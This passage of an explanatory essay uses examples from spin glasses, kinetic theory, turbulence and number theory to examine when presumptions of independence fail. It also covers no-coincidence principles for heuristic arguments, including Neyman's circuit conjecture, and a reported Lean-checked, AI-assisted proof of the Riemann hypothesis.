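Here m_i is the average of spin i. These equations are wrong however large N is, because they treat the neighbours' averages as unrelated to spin i, although spin i helps to determine them. Spin i shifts the average of spin j by an amount proportional to J_ij, and this shift affects spin i in turn through the same J_ij. The resulting effect on spin i is proportional to J_ij², which is never negative, so the contributions from different neighbours add up instead of cancelling.

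Each J_ij² is about 1/N and there are N neighbours, so their sum does not shrink as N grows. With equal couplings of size 1/N, each square is 1/N² and the sum is only 1/N, so the ordinary magnet needs no correction. *Against temperature chaos in naive Thouless-Anderson-Palmer equations* explains the difference this way. Random couplings of size about 1/√N also appear in mean-field theories of neural networks.

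In 1977 David Thouless, Philip Anderson and Richard Palmer published equations that subtract the returned influence:

m_i = tanh((sum of J_ij m_j − (1 − q)m_i/T)/T)

Here q is the average of m_j² over all the spins. The subtracted part is the Onsager reaction term. *Spin glass theory and its new challenge* (2023) describes a related approach, the cavity method, which first calculates the field at a spin's site with that spin removed. The remaining spins then cannot depend on the removed spin's couplings, so we can treat the two as independent.

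The reaction term halves the predicted transition temperature. Near the transition every m_i is small and tanh x is close to x, so the naive equations become

T m_i = sum of J_ij m_j

This has a nonzero solution only if T is an eigenvalue of the coupling matrix. The largest eigenvalue of this random matrix is close to 2, so the naive transition temperature is 2. With the reaction term, the condition is T + 1/T = 2, which gives the correct value of 1.

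For ordinary Ising lattices, the same correction changes the condition for the transition temperature to T + z/T = z, in units of J/k. For the cubic lattice this gives 4.73, compared with 6 before the correction and a true value of 4.51. In five dimensions it gives 8.87, and the true value is 8.78. For the chain the equation has no solution, so the correction rightly removes the false transition. But on the square lattice it turns a gradual transition into a sudden jump, and in three dimensions it leaves the exponent at 1/2. The exponent depends on fluctuations over long distances, and subtracting a spin's effect on itself accounts only for short loops of influence.

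### Negative entropy and Parisi's repair

Sherrington and Kirkpatrick solved their model by a different method. They considered several copies of the magnet with the same couplings and averaged over those couplings. They assumed that all pairs of copies would be equally similar, so that a single number could describe the similarity.

Near absolute zero, the solution gives an impossible entropy of about −0.16 per spin. Entropy here is essentially the logarithm of the number of arrangements available to the spins, so a system of N spins would have e^(−0.16N) arrangements, which is fewer than one. Like the negative average of a square in Christiano and colleagues' cumulant example, this result showed that an assumption was wrong, but not which one.

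In 1979 Giorgio Parisi dropped the assumption that all pairs of copies are equally alike. He sorted the copies into groups, with more resemblance within a group than between groups, then split each group into smaller ones, and so on without end. *The Renormalization Group for Disordered Systems* (2013) notes that the entropy in Parisi's solution is never negative and reaches zero only at zero temperature.

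Another comparison uses the model's lowest possible energy, called the ground-state energy. *A CLuP algorithm to practically achieve ~0.76 SK-model ground state free energy* (2025) gives its value in the original solution, in Parisi's solution with two levels of grouping, and in an early simulation. Koukiou proved a lower bound on this energy without using copies in *The ground state energy of the mean field spin glass model* (2008).

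| Source of the value | Ground-state energy per spin |
|---|---|
| Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's solution | −0.7979 |
| Koukiou's lower bound | −0.7833 |
| Parisi's solution, two levels | −0.7636 |
| Parisi's solution, unlimited levels | −0.7632 |
| Early simulation | −0.75 ± 0.01 |

The original solution gives an energy below the proven bound, so it cannot be right. The energy is only 4.5% too low, so a measurement with an uncertainty of 5% would not have detected the error. *From Maximum Cut to Maximum Independent Set* (2024) reports computer searches that find arrangements with energies of about −0.758, close to Parisi's value.

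Parisi's groups correspond to families of similar arrangements in which the spins can settle. An ordinary magnet has two such families, mostly up and mostly down. Its spins are strongly correlated if we don't know which family the magnet is in, but once we know, spins far apart are nearly independent. At low temperatures, the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model has very many families, arranged like the branches of a tree, and its spins are nearly independent only once we know which family they are in.

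Michel Talagrand proved Parisi's formula for the energy in 2006. *The SK model is infinite step replica symmetry breaking at zero temperature* (2017) proves that no finite number of levels is enough at zero temperature, and *Existence of Full Replica Symmetry Breaking for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Model* (2025) proves that a continuous range of levels occurs at low positive temperatures. These proofs apply when every spin interacts with every other. In real alloys, nearby atoms interact most strongly, and *Spin Glasses* (2025) cautions that the equations with the reaction term do not, on their own, determine how such short-range systems behave.

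## What goes wrong when independence is assumed again at every moment?

Mean-field theory usually describes a system that has settled down, so it can assume independence once. A theory of how a gas changes over time has to assume it again at every collision. But each collision creates a correlation between the two molecules involved, and many small correlations might build up.

In 1872 Ludwig Boltzmann published an equation for f(x, v, t), the density of molecules with velocity v at position x and time t. To calculate how collisions change this density, we need to know how often molecules with velocity v meet molecules with velocity w. That depends on the density of pairs, but the equation for pairs involves the density of triples, and so on. Boltzmann ended the chain with a closure called molecular chaos. As Ernst explains in *Bogoliubov Choh Uhlenbeck Theory*, it assumes that two molecules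 are uncorrelated just before they collide, so the density of pairs about to collide is f(v) × f(w).

Boltzmann's equation implies that entropy, here the average of −ln f, rises until the gas reaches equilibrium. Suppose a collision turns velocities v′ and w′ into v and w. Let a = f(v′)f(w′) and b = f(v)f(w). Under molecular chaos, this collision happens at a rate proportional to a, and the opposite one, which turns v and w into v′ and w′, at a rate proportional to b. Together they change the entropy at a rate proportional to

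(a − b)(ln a − ln b)

This is never negative, because ln a is larger than ln b whenever a is larger than b.

In 1876 Josef Loschmidt objected that Newton's laws work equally well in reverse. If we let a gas evolve for a while and then reverse the velocity of every molecule, the gas retraces its path and its entropy falls. But Boltzmann's equation predicts that the entropy of the reversed gas rises too.

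The equation is wrong about the reversed gas because molecular chaos fails there. Two molecules that have just collided are moving apart from the same point, so the position and velocity of one give information about the other. After the reversal, these correlated molecules are about to collide. The density f doesn't record such correlations, so we can't tell from f alone whether the equation will work.

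### A ring of coloured balls

In the 1950s the mathematician Mark Kac devised a toy model in which we can check the presumption of independence step by step. In one example, a ring has 1,000 positions, each holding a white ball, and 100 of the 1,000 links between neighbouring positions have markers. At each step, every ball moves one position clockwise and switches between white and black if it crosses a marker.

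Suppose we assume at every step that a ball's colour is unrelated to whether a marker lies ahead of it. Then 10% of the white balls and 10% of the black balls change colour at each step, so the difference between the white and black shares is multiplied by 0.8. After 10 steps we would expect 55.4% of the balls to be white. This estimate is reasonable if the markers are placed at random, because each ball is still crossing links for the first time.

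If we reverse the direction of motion, each ball crosses the same markers again in the opposite order, so after 10 more steps every ball is white. Assuming independence at each of those steps would have led us to expect only 50.6% to be white. The assumption also fails without a reversal. After 1,000 steps clockwise, every ball has crossed all 100 markers and is white again, but the estimate gives a difference of about 10⁻⁹⁷ between the shares of the two colors.

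### Hahn's spin echo

In 1950 the physicist Erwin Hahn discovered a similar return to order in atomic nuclei. Many nuclei behave like tiny magnets. A pulse of radio waves can line them up at right angles to a magnetic field. They then rotate around the field and together produce a signal. The field is slightly stronger in some places than in others, so some nuclei rotate faster. After a time τ they point in all directions and the signal has faded.

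A second pulse, applied a time τ after the first, brings the signal back. In the simplest version of the experiment, this pulse flips each nucleus over, so that one that was ahead of the average by an angle θ is now behind by θ. The faster nuclei are still faster, so they catch up. If a nucleus gains on the average at a rate ω, its lead is ωτ just before the second pulse, −ωτ just after it, and −ωτ + ωτ = 0 after another time τ. The nuclei then all point the same way, which produces a signal called an echo.

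Just before the second pulse, the directions of the nuclei were evenly spread, but each nucleus's rotation rate almost completely determined its direction. Someone who knew only the directions, and assumed they were independent of the rates, would have predicted no echo.

The echo is weaker than the original signal because the nuclei also interact with their surroundings in ways that the second pulse does not undo. The spin echo shows that apparently lost correlations can return, but it does not directly test Boltzmann's equation. The pulse reverses fading caused by differences in the field, not by collisions, and nobody can reverse the motion of every molecule in a gas.

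### When molecular chaos is provably right

Mathematicians have proved that molecular chaos works for an idealised gas. *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews the proofs. The molecules are hard spheres of diameter ε that interact only on contact. As ε shrinks towards zero, the number of molecules grows like 1/ε² in three dimensions, which keeps the mean free time, the average time between a molecule's collisions, about the same. The share of the volume that the molecules fill shrinks in proportion to ε, so the gas becomes more dilute.

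In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved that if the molecules start out independent, apart from not overlapping, then their density follows Boltzmann's equation in this limit. But his theorem covers only a small fraction of the mean free time, which is about a billionth of a second in ordinary air, so most molecules have not yet collided by the end of the period it covers. Lanford's proof adds up the contributions of all possible collision histories up to time t. Histories with n collisions contribute at most about (Ct)ⁿ for some constant C, so this bound guarantees a finite sum only when t is less than 1/C.

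We cannot reach longer times by stopping after a short interval, checking that the molecules are still nearly independent, and applying the theorem again. Deng, Hani and Ma (2024) explain why in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics*. Suppose near-independence at one moment guaranteed that the gas follows Boltzmann's equation for the next interval. If we reversed all the velocities at the end of the first interval, the correlations would be as small as before by any natural measure of size, so the entropy would have to keep rising. But the reversed gas returns to its initial state, which had lower entropy.

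Deng and his colleagues therefore kept track of how the correlations arose. At the end of each short interval, they used Boltzmann's equation for the independent part of the gas and traced only the correlated groups of molecules back through their earlier collisions. The difficulty comes from recollisions, in which molecules already linked by earlier collisions meet again. Each additional recollision multiplies the number of possible histories by at most a power of ln(1/ε) and the probability of a history by a positive power of ε. When ε is small, the decrease in probability far outweighs the increase in the number of histories, so the total correlation remains small.

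With this method, Deng and colleagues proved that the gas follows Boltzmann's equation for any length of time under these conditions:

- The molecules are hard spheres, and the gas approaches the dilute limit.
- They start out independent, apart from not overlapping, and their initial density varies smoothly.
- Boltzmann's equation has a solution for the whole period, and in that solution the density stays bounded and very fast molecules stay very rare.

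The theorem also covers periods that grow as ε shrinks, but the proof allows them to grow only about as fast as ln ln(1/ε), which is about 3 for ε = 10⁻¹⁰. Deng and colleagues do not expect that limit to be the best possible.

The correlations are small in total but concentrated in the rare arrangements where molecules have just collided. In the reversed gas, every collision that undoes an earlier one begins from such an arrangement. A random sample of molecules would therefore give little evidence that Boltzmann's equation was about to fail, just as a random sample of intervals would probably miss the ones in Maier's theorem.

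In 2025 the same three mathematicians extended their result to a gas in a periodic box, where a molecule that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite one. They used it to derive equations of fluid flow, a step David Hilbert had called for in 1900 as part of his sixth problem. Spektrum's *Fields-Medaille 2026* reports that Yu Deng received the Fields Medal for his work on this problem. The fluid result requires strong smoothness assumptions, which shock waves violate. Bodineau and colleagues add that a direct derivation for dense fluids is far from understood, and that the dilute limit for forces with unlimited range is fully open.

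### Molecules that meet again

Recollisions disappear in the dilute limit, but real gases have a fixed density. In the 1950s and early 1960s, physicists hoped to correct Boltzmann's equation by adding the effects of larger and larger groups of molecules. If n is the number of molecules per unit volume, the viscosity would be

η₀ + η₁n + η₂n² + …

In the series for viscosity, Boltzmann's equation gives η₀, groups of three molecules give η₁, groups of four give η₂, and so on. A similar series works well for the pressure of a gas in equilibrium. But in 1965 several physicists discovered that almost every term in the viscosity series is infinite, as Dorfman, Kirkpatrick and Sengers recount in *Why Non-equilibrium is Different* (2015).

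To see why, suppose molecules 1 and 2 collide and move apart, and after a time t molecule 3 knocks molecule 2 back towards molecule 1. The distance between molecules 1 and 2 is then proportional to t, so the share of directions in which molecule 2 hits molecule 1 again is proportional to 1/t in two dimensions and 1/t² in three. To find η₁, we add up this share over all times. In two dimensions the total grows like ln t, without limit. In three dimensions the total is finite for three molecules. With four, the time of an additional collision can also vary, which contributes another factor of t, so the total again grows like ln t.

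The calculation goes wrong because it treats each group as if it were alone in space. In a real gas, other molecules would interrupt these long flights. With suitable units, the chance of travelling for a time t without a collision is e^(−nt), which we can expand as

1 − nt + (nt)²/2 − …

As t increases, the full expression shrinks to zero, but each term after the first grows without limit. Kyozi Kawasaki and Irwin Oppenheim therefore added up the most divergent terms before letting t grow. In three dimensions, this replaces the infinite term with one proportional to n² ln n. Dorfman and colleagues report quite good agreement between the corrected formula and simulations of moderately dense gases. But the fix was incomplete. In 1966 R. Goldman argued that the new formulas still contained slowly decaying correlations, and in 1968 Yves Pomeau found that the totals were still infinite in two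 dimensions.

### Correlations that fade slowly

To measure how quickly a molecule's motion becomes unrelated to its past, we can average the product of its velocity now and its velocity a time t later. If every collision removed the same fraction of the remaining correlation, regardless of earlier collisions, this average would decay exponentially.

Berni Alder and Tom Wainwright tested this with computer simulations of hard disks and hard spheres, published in 1967 and 1970. Between about 10 and 30 mean free times, the correlation fell like 1/t for disks and 1/t^(3/2) for spheres. For spheres, it therefore fell by a factor of about 5 over that period. If it had shrunk by a factor of e in each mean free time, it would have fallen by a factor of almost 500 million.

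The slow decay, or long-time tail, comes from the conservation of momentum. A moving molecule passes its momentum to its neighbours, which pass it to theirs. After a time t, this momentum has spread over a region about √(νt) wide, where ν measures how quickly viscosity spreads momentum. In d dimensions, the region contains about n(νt)^(d/2) molecules. If they share the original momentum, each has on average an extra velocity of about

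v / (n(νt)^(d/2))

in the original direction, where v is the first molecule's initial speed. That molecule is usually still in the region, so it gets some of its own momentum back, and the correlation decays like 1/t^(d/2).

Recollisions lead to the same power of t, because after two molecules collide, each follows something like a random walk, and the probability that they meet again at time t is proportional to 1/t^(d/2). Dorfman and E. G. D. Cohen used kinetic theory to calculate the size and exponent of the tail, and both matched the simulations.

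The tail matters most in two dimensions. To calculate how fast molecules diffuse, we add up the velocity correlation over all times. Isobe (2008), in *Long Time Tail of the Velocity Autocorrelation Function*, notes that if the correlation decays as 1/t, this total grows logarithmically without limit. A two-dimensional fluid therefore has no fixed diffusion coefficient. In practice, according to *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026), the size of the system or the length of the observation stops the growth. In three dimensions the total is finite, and the tail only changes its value.

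Alder and Wainwright's result is consistent with the proofs about dilute gases. In ordinary air, a cube one mean free path wide contains several thousand molecules, so each molecule gets back only a tiny share of its momentum. As the gas becomes more dilute, the number of molecules in such a cube grows and the tail disappears. But at any fixed density, a correlation that decays as a power of t eventually exceeds one that decays exponentially, so assuming molecular chaos gives the wrong long-term rate of decay even when the correlation is very small.

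### Fifteen balls on a pool table

Christiano and colleagues describe a simpler system in which an exponential estimate misses a power of t. Fifteen pool balls of radius 1 centimetre start at random positions in the left half of a frictionless table 2 metres long and 1 metre wide. Each moves at 1 metre per second in a random direction, and all collisions are perfectly elastic. We want the probability that most of the balls are in the left half after 20 seconds.

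An exact description of the table takes 60 numbers, two coordinates and two velocity components for each of the 15 balls. If we assume that different balls are independent at every moment, we need only the probability distribution of the four numbers for a single ball. We move this distribution forward in small time steps, accounting for bounces off the walls and collisions with 14 other balls drawn from the same distribution. The amount of computation does not depend on the number of balls, so the method would also work for 10²⁰ gas molecules.

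The estimated probability that a given ball is in the left half approaches 1/2 exponentially fast and is extremely close to it by 20 seconds. Assuming independence again gives a probability of almost exactly 1/2 that most of the balls are in the left half.

But suppose all fifteen balls start out moving almost parallel to the line that divides the table in half, far enough apart sideways that they bounce back and forth along separate tracks, never collide and stay in the left half. To drift sideways by less than 1 centimetre in t seconds, a ball's direction must be within 0.01/t radians of the dividing line. The probability of this is proportional to 1/t, and is about 1 in 3,100 for t = 20. All fifteen balls must do this, because a ball crossing the table would soon run into the others. Since their starting directions are independent, the probability that they all do is proportional to t^(−15).

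After 20 seconds this is roughly 10⁻⁵², so it makes no practical difference to the answer of 1/2, and random simulations would never find it. But the estimate of how far the true probability is from 1/2 eventually becomes wrong by an enormous factor. This is because doubling t always divides t^(−15) by 32,768, but divides a decaying exponential by far more once t is large enough. According to Christiano and colleagues, the balls on parallel tracks account for most of the bias towards the left half when t is large.

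Two balls on separate parallel tracks will never collide. The estimate misses this possibility because it gives every pair a new chance to collide at each moment, however long they have travelled without colliding.

Christiano and colleagues also consider physical systems in which complex life could arise. An estimate of this kind would be completely wrong if life did arise, so proving it accurate would require proving that life rarely evolves in the system, which seems extremely hard for large systems.

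### Negative energy in turbulence

Turbulent flow contains eddies of many sizes. Large eddies pass energy to smaller ones, until viscosity turns the motion of the smallest into heat. Physicists want to predict the average energy of eddies of each size. As with the gas, the equations form an endless chain. Energy is the average of a squared velocity, and its rate of change depends on averages of products of three velocities. Those depend on averages of products of four, and so on.

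The quasi-normal closure ends this chain by setting the fourth-order cumulants to zero. If a, b, c and d are velocities with average zero, this means that

E[abcd] = E[ab]E[cd] + E[ac]E[bd] + E[ad]E[bc]

This equation holds exactly for normal random variables. The closure is only "quasi" normal because it keeps the averages of products of three velocities. If the velocities were exactly normal with average zero, these averages would be zero, and no energy would pass between eddies of different sizes.

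In 1963 Yoshimitsu Ogura calculated what this closure predicts for decaying turbulence. *Investigation of the transfer and dissipation of energy in isotropic turbulence* (2013) reports that the predicted energy became negative for some sizes of eddy, the same kind of impossible result that Christiano and colleagues' cumulant estimator can give. Ogura's problem became worse at lower viscosity, when turbulence is stronger.

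We can see the cause in a simplified equation for one of the third-order averages, T. Let S be the contribution from products of second-order averages and λ the rate at which viscosity damps T. Then T changes at the rate S − λT. If S is constant and T starts at zero,

T = S(1 − e^(−λt))/λ

When viscosity is low, λ is small and T grows almost in proportion to time for a long period. Since T controls the transfer of energy, it can eventually remove more energy from eddies of some size than they have. *How Does Radio AGN Feedback Feed Back?* (2010) notes that in experiments the third-order averages stop growing. In a real fluid, eddies distort one another and break one another up, which destroys old correlations. The fourth-order cumulants include this effect, so setting them to zero removes it.

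In 1970 Steven Orszag restored the missing effect by hand, adding a second damping rate, μ, for the distortion of eddies by one another, so that T levels off at S/(λ + μ). For eddies of wavenumber k, which is larger for smaller eddies, he made μ proportional to √(k³E(k)), where E(k) is the energy at that wavenumber. *Influence of initial conditions on the large-scale dynamo growth rate* (2013) points out that this formula gives small eddies less damping than large ones if the energy falls faster than 1/k³, and later researchers changed the formula for this reason.

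Extra damping alone did not guarantee that energies stayed positive, so the usual version of the repair also replaces the flow's full history with its present state and a relaxation time. This gives the eddy-damped quasi-normal Markovian closure (EDQNM), whose energies are never negative.

Because of its damping, EDQNM no longer follows from just the equations of motion and a presumption of independence. *Statistical Dynamics and Subgrid Modelling of Turbulence* (2024) explains that the damping includes an empirical parameter and has a form chosen to agree with the accepted theory of how energy is distributed among eddies. *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times* recommends adjusting the damping until the predicted energies resemble those in full simulations. After that adjustment, agreement with those energies is weak evidence for the closure's assumptions.

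EDQNM also leaves out intermittency, the tendency of turbulence to concentrate in rare, violent bursts. *Cascades and transitions in turbulent flows* (2018) attributes this to the assumption that the velocities are nearly normally distributed, an assumption the repair kept.

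## Does every surprising regularity turn out to have an explanation?

When an independence estimate failed badly in the cases so far, someone usually found the dependence it left out. For example, quadratic reciprocity accounts for the squares missing from circle packings, and the spread of momentum accounts for the long-time tail in fluids. Many mathematicians expect this to happen every time. Timothy Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, calls this the no-coincidence principle, which says that if an "apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. He argues that when mathematicians call an unproved statement probable, they are judging whether a reason for it is likely to exist.

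One of Gowers's examples is the belief that π is normal, which means that every string of digits appears in π as often as it would among random digits. When he wrote, nobody could rule out that all the digits are 0 or 1 from some point on. He believes π is normal because a bias would need a cause, and nearly every cause he can imagine would produce a visible bias within the first million digits. Nobody had found one in the 62.8 trillion digits calculated by then.

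The second step of this argument is weaker than the first. In a variant of Maier's theorem, a simple cause produces a lasting excess of primes that cannot appear until ln x is above 10²⁰. Gowers gives a different warning:

e^(π√163) = 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…

A random number would be this close to a whole number about 1.5 times in a trillion. The cause is a series that begins

e^(π√163) = 640,320³ + 744 − 196,884/e^(π√163) + …

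The first two terms are whole numbers and the third is about 7.5 × 10⁻¹³ in size. This explains why the number is so close to a whole number, but anyone who concluded from the twelve nines that it is whole would be wrong.

### A version for heuristic arguments

Christiano and colleagues set out a stronger version in an appendix. They imagine a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a statement and a list of arguments about it and returns a probability. The estimator is sound if each true statement has some positive level to which further arguments can restore its probability, whatever arguments came before.

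This condition is demanding for statements about all whole numbers. Suppose each n from 2 up independently has a 1/n chance of breaking a rule. The chance that the rule survives up to N is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × (N − 1)/N = 1/N, which approaches zero as N grows. If the chance of an exception is 1/n² instead, the chance that the rule survives approaches 1/2. So if a rule holds for every n, soundness requires an argument that exceptions become rare fast enough.

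An estimator could meet the condition trivially by always adopting the conclusion of the last argument, or by counting a long run of examples as an argument. Christiano and colleagues are interested only in estimators that deduce their answers from the definition of the quantity being estimated.

They also argue that if the estimator's probabilities are well calibrated, we should expect at most about one true statement among the k-bit statements to which it assigns a probability below 2^(−k), because there are at most 2^k statements of that length. We should therefore expect larger coincidences among longer statements. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of a 1% coincidence that takes ten bits to describe. There are about 1,000 descriptions of that length, so about ten such coincidences should occur, and the principle does not imply that each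 has a reason.

Six nines in a row begin at the 762nd decimal place of π. If the digits were random, the chance of six equal digits starting that early would be about 0.7%. But people might have noticed any of hundreds of equally simple patterns, so this one is a coincidence that needs no explanation.

### Neyman's version for circuits

Gowers's principle is hard to test because "outrageous" and "reason" have no exact definitions. Eric Neyman proposed a precise version in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). His version concerns reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs.

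Suppose such a circuit turns 3n bits into 3n bits. We can call it exceptional if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the outputs look random, each has a 2^(−n) chance of ending in n zeros, so we expect 2ⁿ of them to do so. Presuming independence, the chance that none of them does is

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10 this is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. But exceptional circuits exist. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns every input that ends in zeros into an output that ends in ones.

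Neyman's conjecture is that a program can check explanations for this property. The program reads a circuit and a proposed explanation, and its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of their size. It must satisfy two conditions:

- For every exceptional circuit, the program accepts some explanation whose length is at most a fixed power of the circuit's size.
- For 99% of random circuits, the program accepts no explanation.

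If the second condition required 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the much stronger claim that every fact of this kind has a short proof. Requiring only 99% allows the program to accept explanations that make the property plausible without proving it. For instance, a circuit might leave its first n bits unchanged and scramble the rest. The scrambled part then has only 2ⁿ relevant starting points, and the chance that none gives an output that ends in n zeros is about 1/e, or 37%. The program should accept this explanation for all such circuits, even though only some are exceptional.

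An earlier version of the conjecture was about circuits that output 1 on every input. Neyman rejected it partly because a program could check a few random inputs and ignore the explanation. Only about one relevant input in 2ⁿ would reveal that a typical circuit lacks the newer property, so sampling is impractical when n is large.

There is little evidence about the conjecture. Neyman reports that small exceptional circuits generated in one way had structure that made the property obvious. In *refuting NCP*, the sceptic awestover expects the principle to hold for many compressible systems, for uninteresting reasons, but not in general. Neyman thinks that even if the conjecture is true, it probably cannot be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that are exceptional by chance.

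The conjecture also doesn't provide a way to find an explanation. Cryptographers can scramble a circuit so that it computes the same outputs but hides how it works. Christiano and colleagues point out that we could still run the scrambled circuit on random inputs, but an efficient proof that it always outputs 1 would require unscrambling it. The person who scrambled it might have a short explanation that nobody else could find in practice.

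### How long explanations took

Christiano and colleagues predict that whenever mathematicians find a regularity in data, they will eventually find a heuristic argument for it. They also predict that researchers who picked a currently unexplained regularity and studied it thoroughly would very likely find such an argument in months or years rather than decades.

| Regularity | Noticed | Explained | Delay |
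|---|---|---|---|
| More primes of the form 4n + 3 than 4n + 1 | 1853 | 1994 | 141 years |
| Monstrous moonshine | 1978 | 1992 | 14 years |
| Last digits of consecutive primes | 2002 | 2016 | 14 years |
| Murmurations of elliptic curves | 2022 | 2023 | about 1 year |
| Squares missing from circle packings | 2023 | 2023 | less than 1 year |

The length of the first delay depends on what counts as an explanation. Here it ends when Rubinstein and Sarnak calculated how often primes of the form 4n + 3 lead. Mathematicians already knew the basic reason, the squares of primes, though Christiano and colleagues believe that nobody recognised it for many decades after Chebyshev's letter.

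The series for e^(π√163) comes from the j-function, which number theorists use to study elliptic curves, and one of its coefficients is 196,884. Monstrous moonshine began in 1978, when John McKay noticed that 196,884 = 196,883 + 1. The number 196,883 came from an apparently unrelated subject. It is the smallest number of dimensions in which the Monster, a collection of about 8 × 10⁵³ symmetries, can act without leaving everything fixed. The next coefficient of the j-function follows the same pattern: 21,493,760 = 21,296,876 + 196,883 + 1, where 21,296,876 is the next basic dimension for the Monster.

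In the 1980s Igor Frenkel, James Lepowsky and Arne Meurman built an infinite-dimensional object with the Monster's symmetries. It consists of layers whose dimensions are the coefficients of the j-function. In 1992 Richard Borcherds proved that this object also has the other properties John Conway and Simon Norton had conjectured. The numbers from the Monster match those from the j-function because both describe the dimensions of this object's layers.

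Murmurations are waves in averages over many elliptic curves. When we count the solutions of a curve's equation using remainders on division by a prime p, we usually get a number close to p + 1. In 2022 Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov averaged the difference between this count and p + 1 over thousands of similar curves. The average rises and falls as p increases, in opposite directions for two classes of curves. In 2023 Nina Zubrilina proved a formula for such waves in modular forms, a larger family in which elliptic curves correspond to a small part. Her result explains how the waves arise, but it does not automatically give the formula for elliptic curves alone.

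All five regularities now have explanations. The shorter recent delays don't show that mathematicians are getting faster, because a regularity noticed in 2022 can be in this table only if someone explained it within four years.

### Would anyone remember the unexplained cases?

A more serious problem with the table is that people may be more likely to remember regularities that have explanations. Christiano and colleagues doubt this. They argue that a completely inexplicable regularity would fascinate researchers and be especially hard to forget.

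The last-digit bias, by contrast, became widely known only when Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan published an explanation, 14 years after Ko's counts. Researchers may also discard a strange pattern as an error. James Rickards at first guessed that the missing curvatures were an error.

Mathematicians also choose which subjects to study. Christiano and colleagues note that number theory flourished because people could prove interesting things about primes, while few people work on systems where proofs have been hard to find. They use this to explain why proofs succeed so often. The same choice could make heuristic explanations seem to succeed more often than they would in a random sample of regularities.

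Flory's polymer formula may be an unexplained case that people did remember, since its accuracy still puzzled Grosberg in 2023. But a short formula that comes within about 2% of the right exponent is a far smaller coincidence than an exceptional circuit. A better test of the prediction would be to list new regularities as people find them and later count how many have been explained. Christiano and colleagues ask how many well-studied regularities remain unexplained but do not give a count.

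### Truths that may have no proof

John Conway argued in *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems* that even very simple statements can be true and unprovable. According to Drozd's *collatz arithmetic* (2022), Conway also believed that nobody could prove such statements unprovable. ThatsMaths' *Amusical Permutations and Unsettleable Problems* (2023) describes one of Conway's examples as an attempt to find a simple sequence with undecidable behaviour.

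In that example, we multiply each even number by 3/2, and we multiply each odd number by 3/4 and round to the nearest whole number. Starting from 8, this gives 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34, 51, 38, 57, 43, 32, 48, 72 and so on. Does the sequence ever return to 8?

If even and odd numbers turn up as randomly as heads and tails, an average pair of steps multiplies the number by 3/2 × 3/4 = 9/8. After 1,000 steps it should typically be about 10²⁶ times larger. To return, the sequence would need an extremely unlikely run of odd numbers, so it almost certainly never does. This estimate is not a proof, though, and the apparent lack of structure that makes it convincing also leaves no pattern to base a proof on.

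Christiano and colleagues hold a similar view and give a simpler example. Suppose a complicated function f returns 0 or 1 for each whole number, with no pattern or bias. For every N above 100, more than 1% of its first N values should be 1. If the values were fair coin flips, the chance of an exception would be about 4 × 10⁻²⁹, but if f has no structure, it seems impossible to prove that there are no exceptions.

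These examples are compatible with the no-coincidence principle, because the independence estimate already gives a reason to expect each statement to be true. A counterexample would have to be a true statement that looks extremely unlikely under every available argument.

The best candidate Christiano and colleagues know of for a surprising regularity with no explanation is the consistency of strong axiom systems, such as ZFC, the standard axioms for most of mathematics. Infinitely many proofs are possible from these axioms, and if each had some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost certainly would. Yet mathematicians believe that ZFC is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

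There may be a reason for ZFC's consistency. Its axioms describe sets that we can build in stages, starting from the simplest. If the stages continue far enough, they produce a collection that satisfies all the axioms, so the axioms cannot lead to a contradiction. ZFC cannot prove that the stages continue that far, and Christiano and colleagues have no idea whether a good heuristic estimator would rate this as plausible. Their prediction about regularities excludes such statements.

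### The Riemann hypothesis has a proof that few can explain

The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how certain a proof can make a result without explaining it. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

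He released about 17 million lines of Lean code with a four-page note, but no paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities had checked the proof against four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published the week before:

1. The formal statement must mean what people think it means. Alpöge proved a statement of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib and that experts had vetted.
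2. The code must compile. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code must prove that exact statement. Two independent programs confirmed that it does.
4. The proof must not exploit a bug in Lean. Several independent checkers accepted the exported proof.

Two of the checkers have formal proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. One independent checker processed the 61.6-gigabyte export in under 28 minutes, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026).

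None of this explains why the hypothesis holds. Two days after the release, KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) noted that nobody had yet understood the proof. Torres reports Terence Tao's first impression that the proof draws on much of the Langlands program, a network of links between number theory and other fields. Torres also reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years.

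Christiano and colleagues suggested why a very long proof can be a bad explanation. We can prove that a circuit with n input bits always outputs 1 by trying every input, but this replaces one surprising fact with 2ⁿ checks that each seem to succeed by coincidence. They suggest scoring an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the fact, minus the explanation's length, though they consider this formula too crude. A 61.6-gigabyte proof would score very badly, but the ideas behind it may take far less space to state than the code.

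The coin-flip argument for the Riemann hypothesis takes only a paragraph, but it doesn't explain why the known links between the Möbius values never add up to a drift. The 17-million-line proof guarantees that they don't, so a reader who wants the reason has to find it there.

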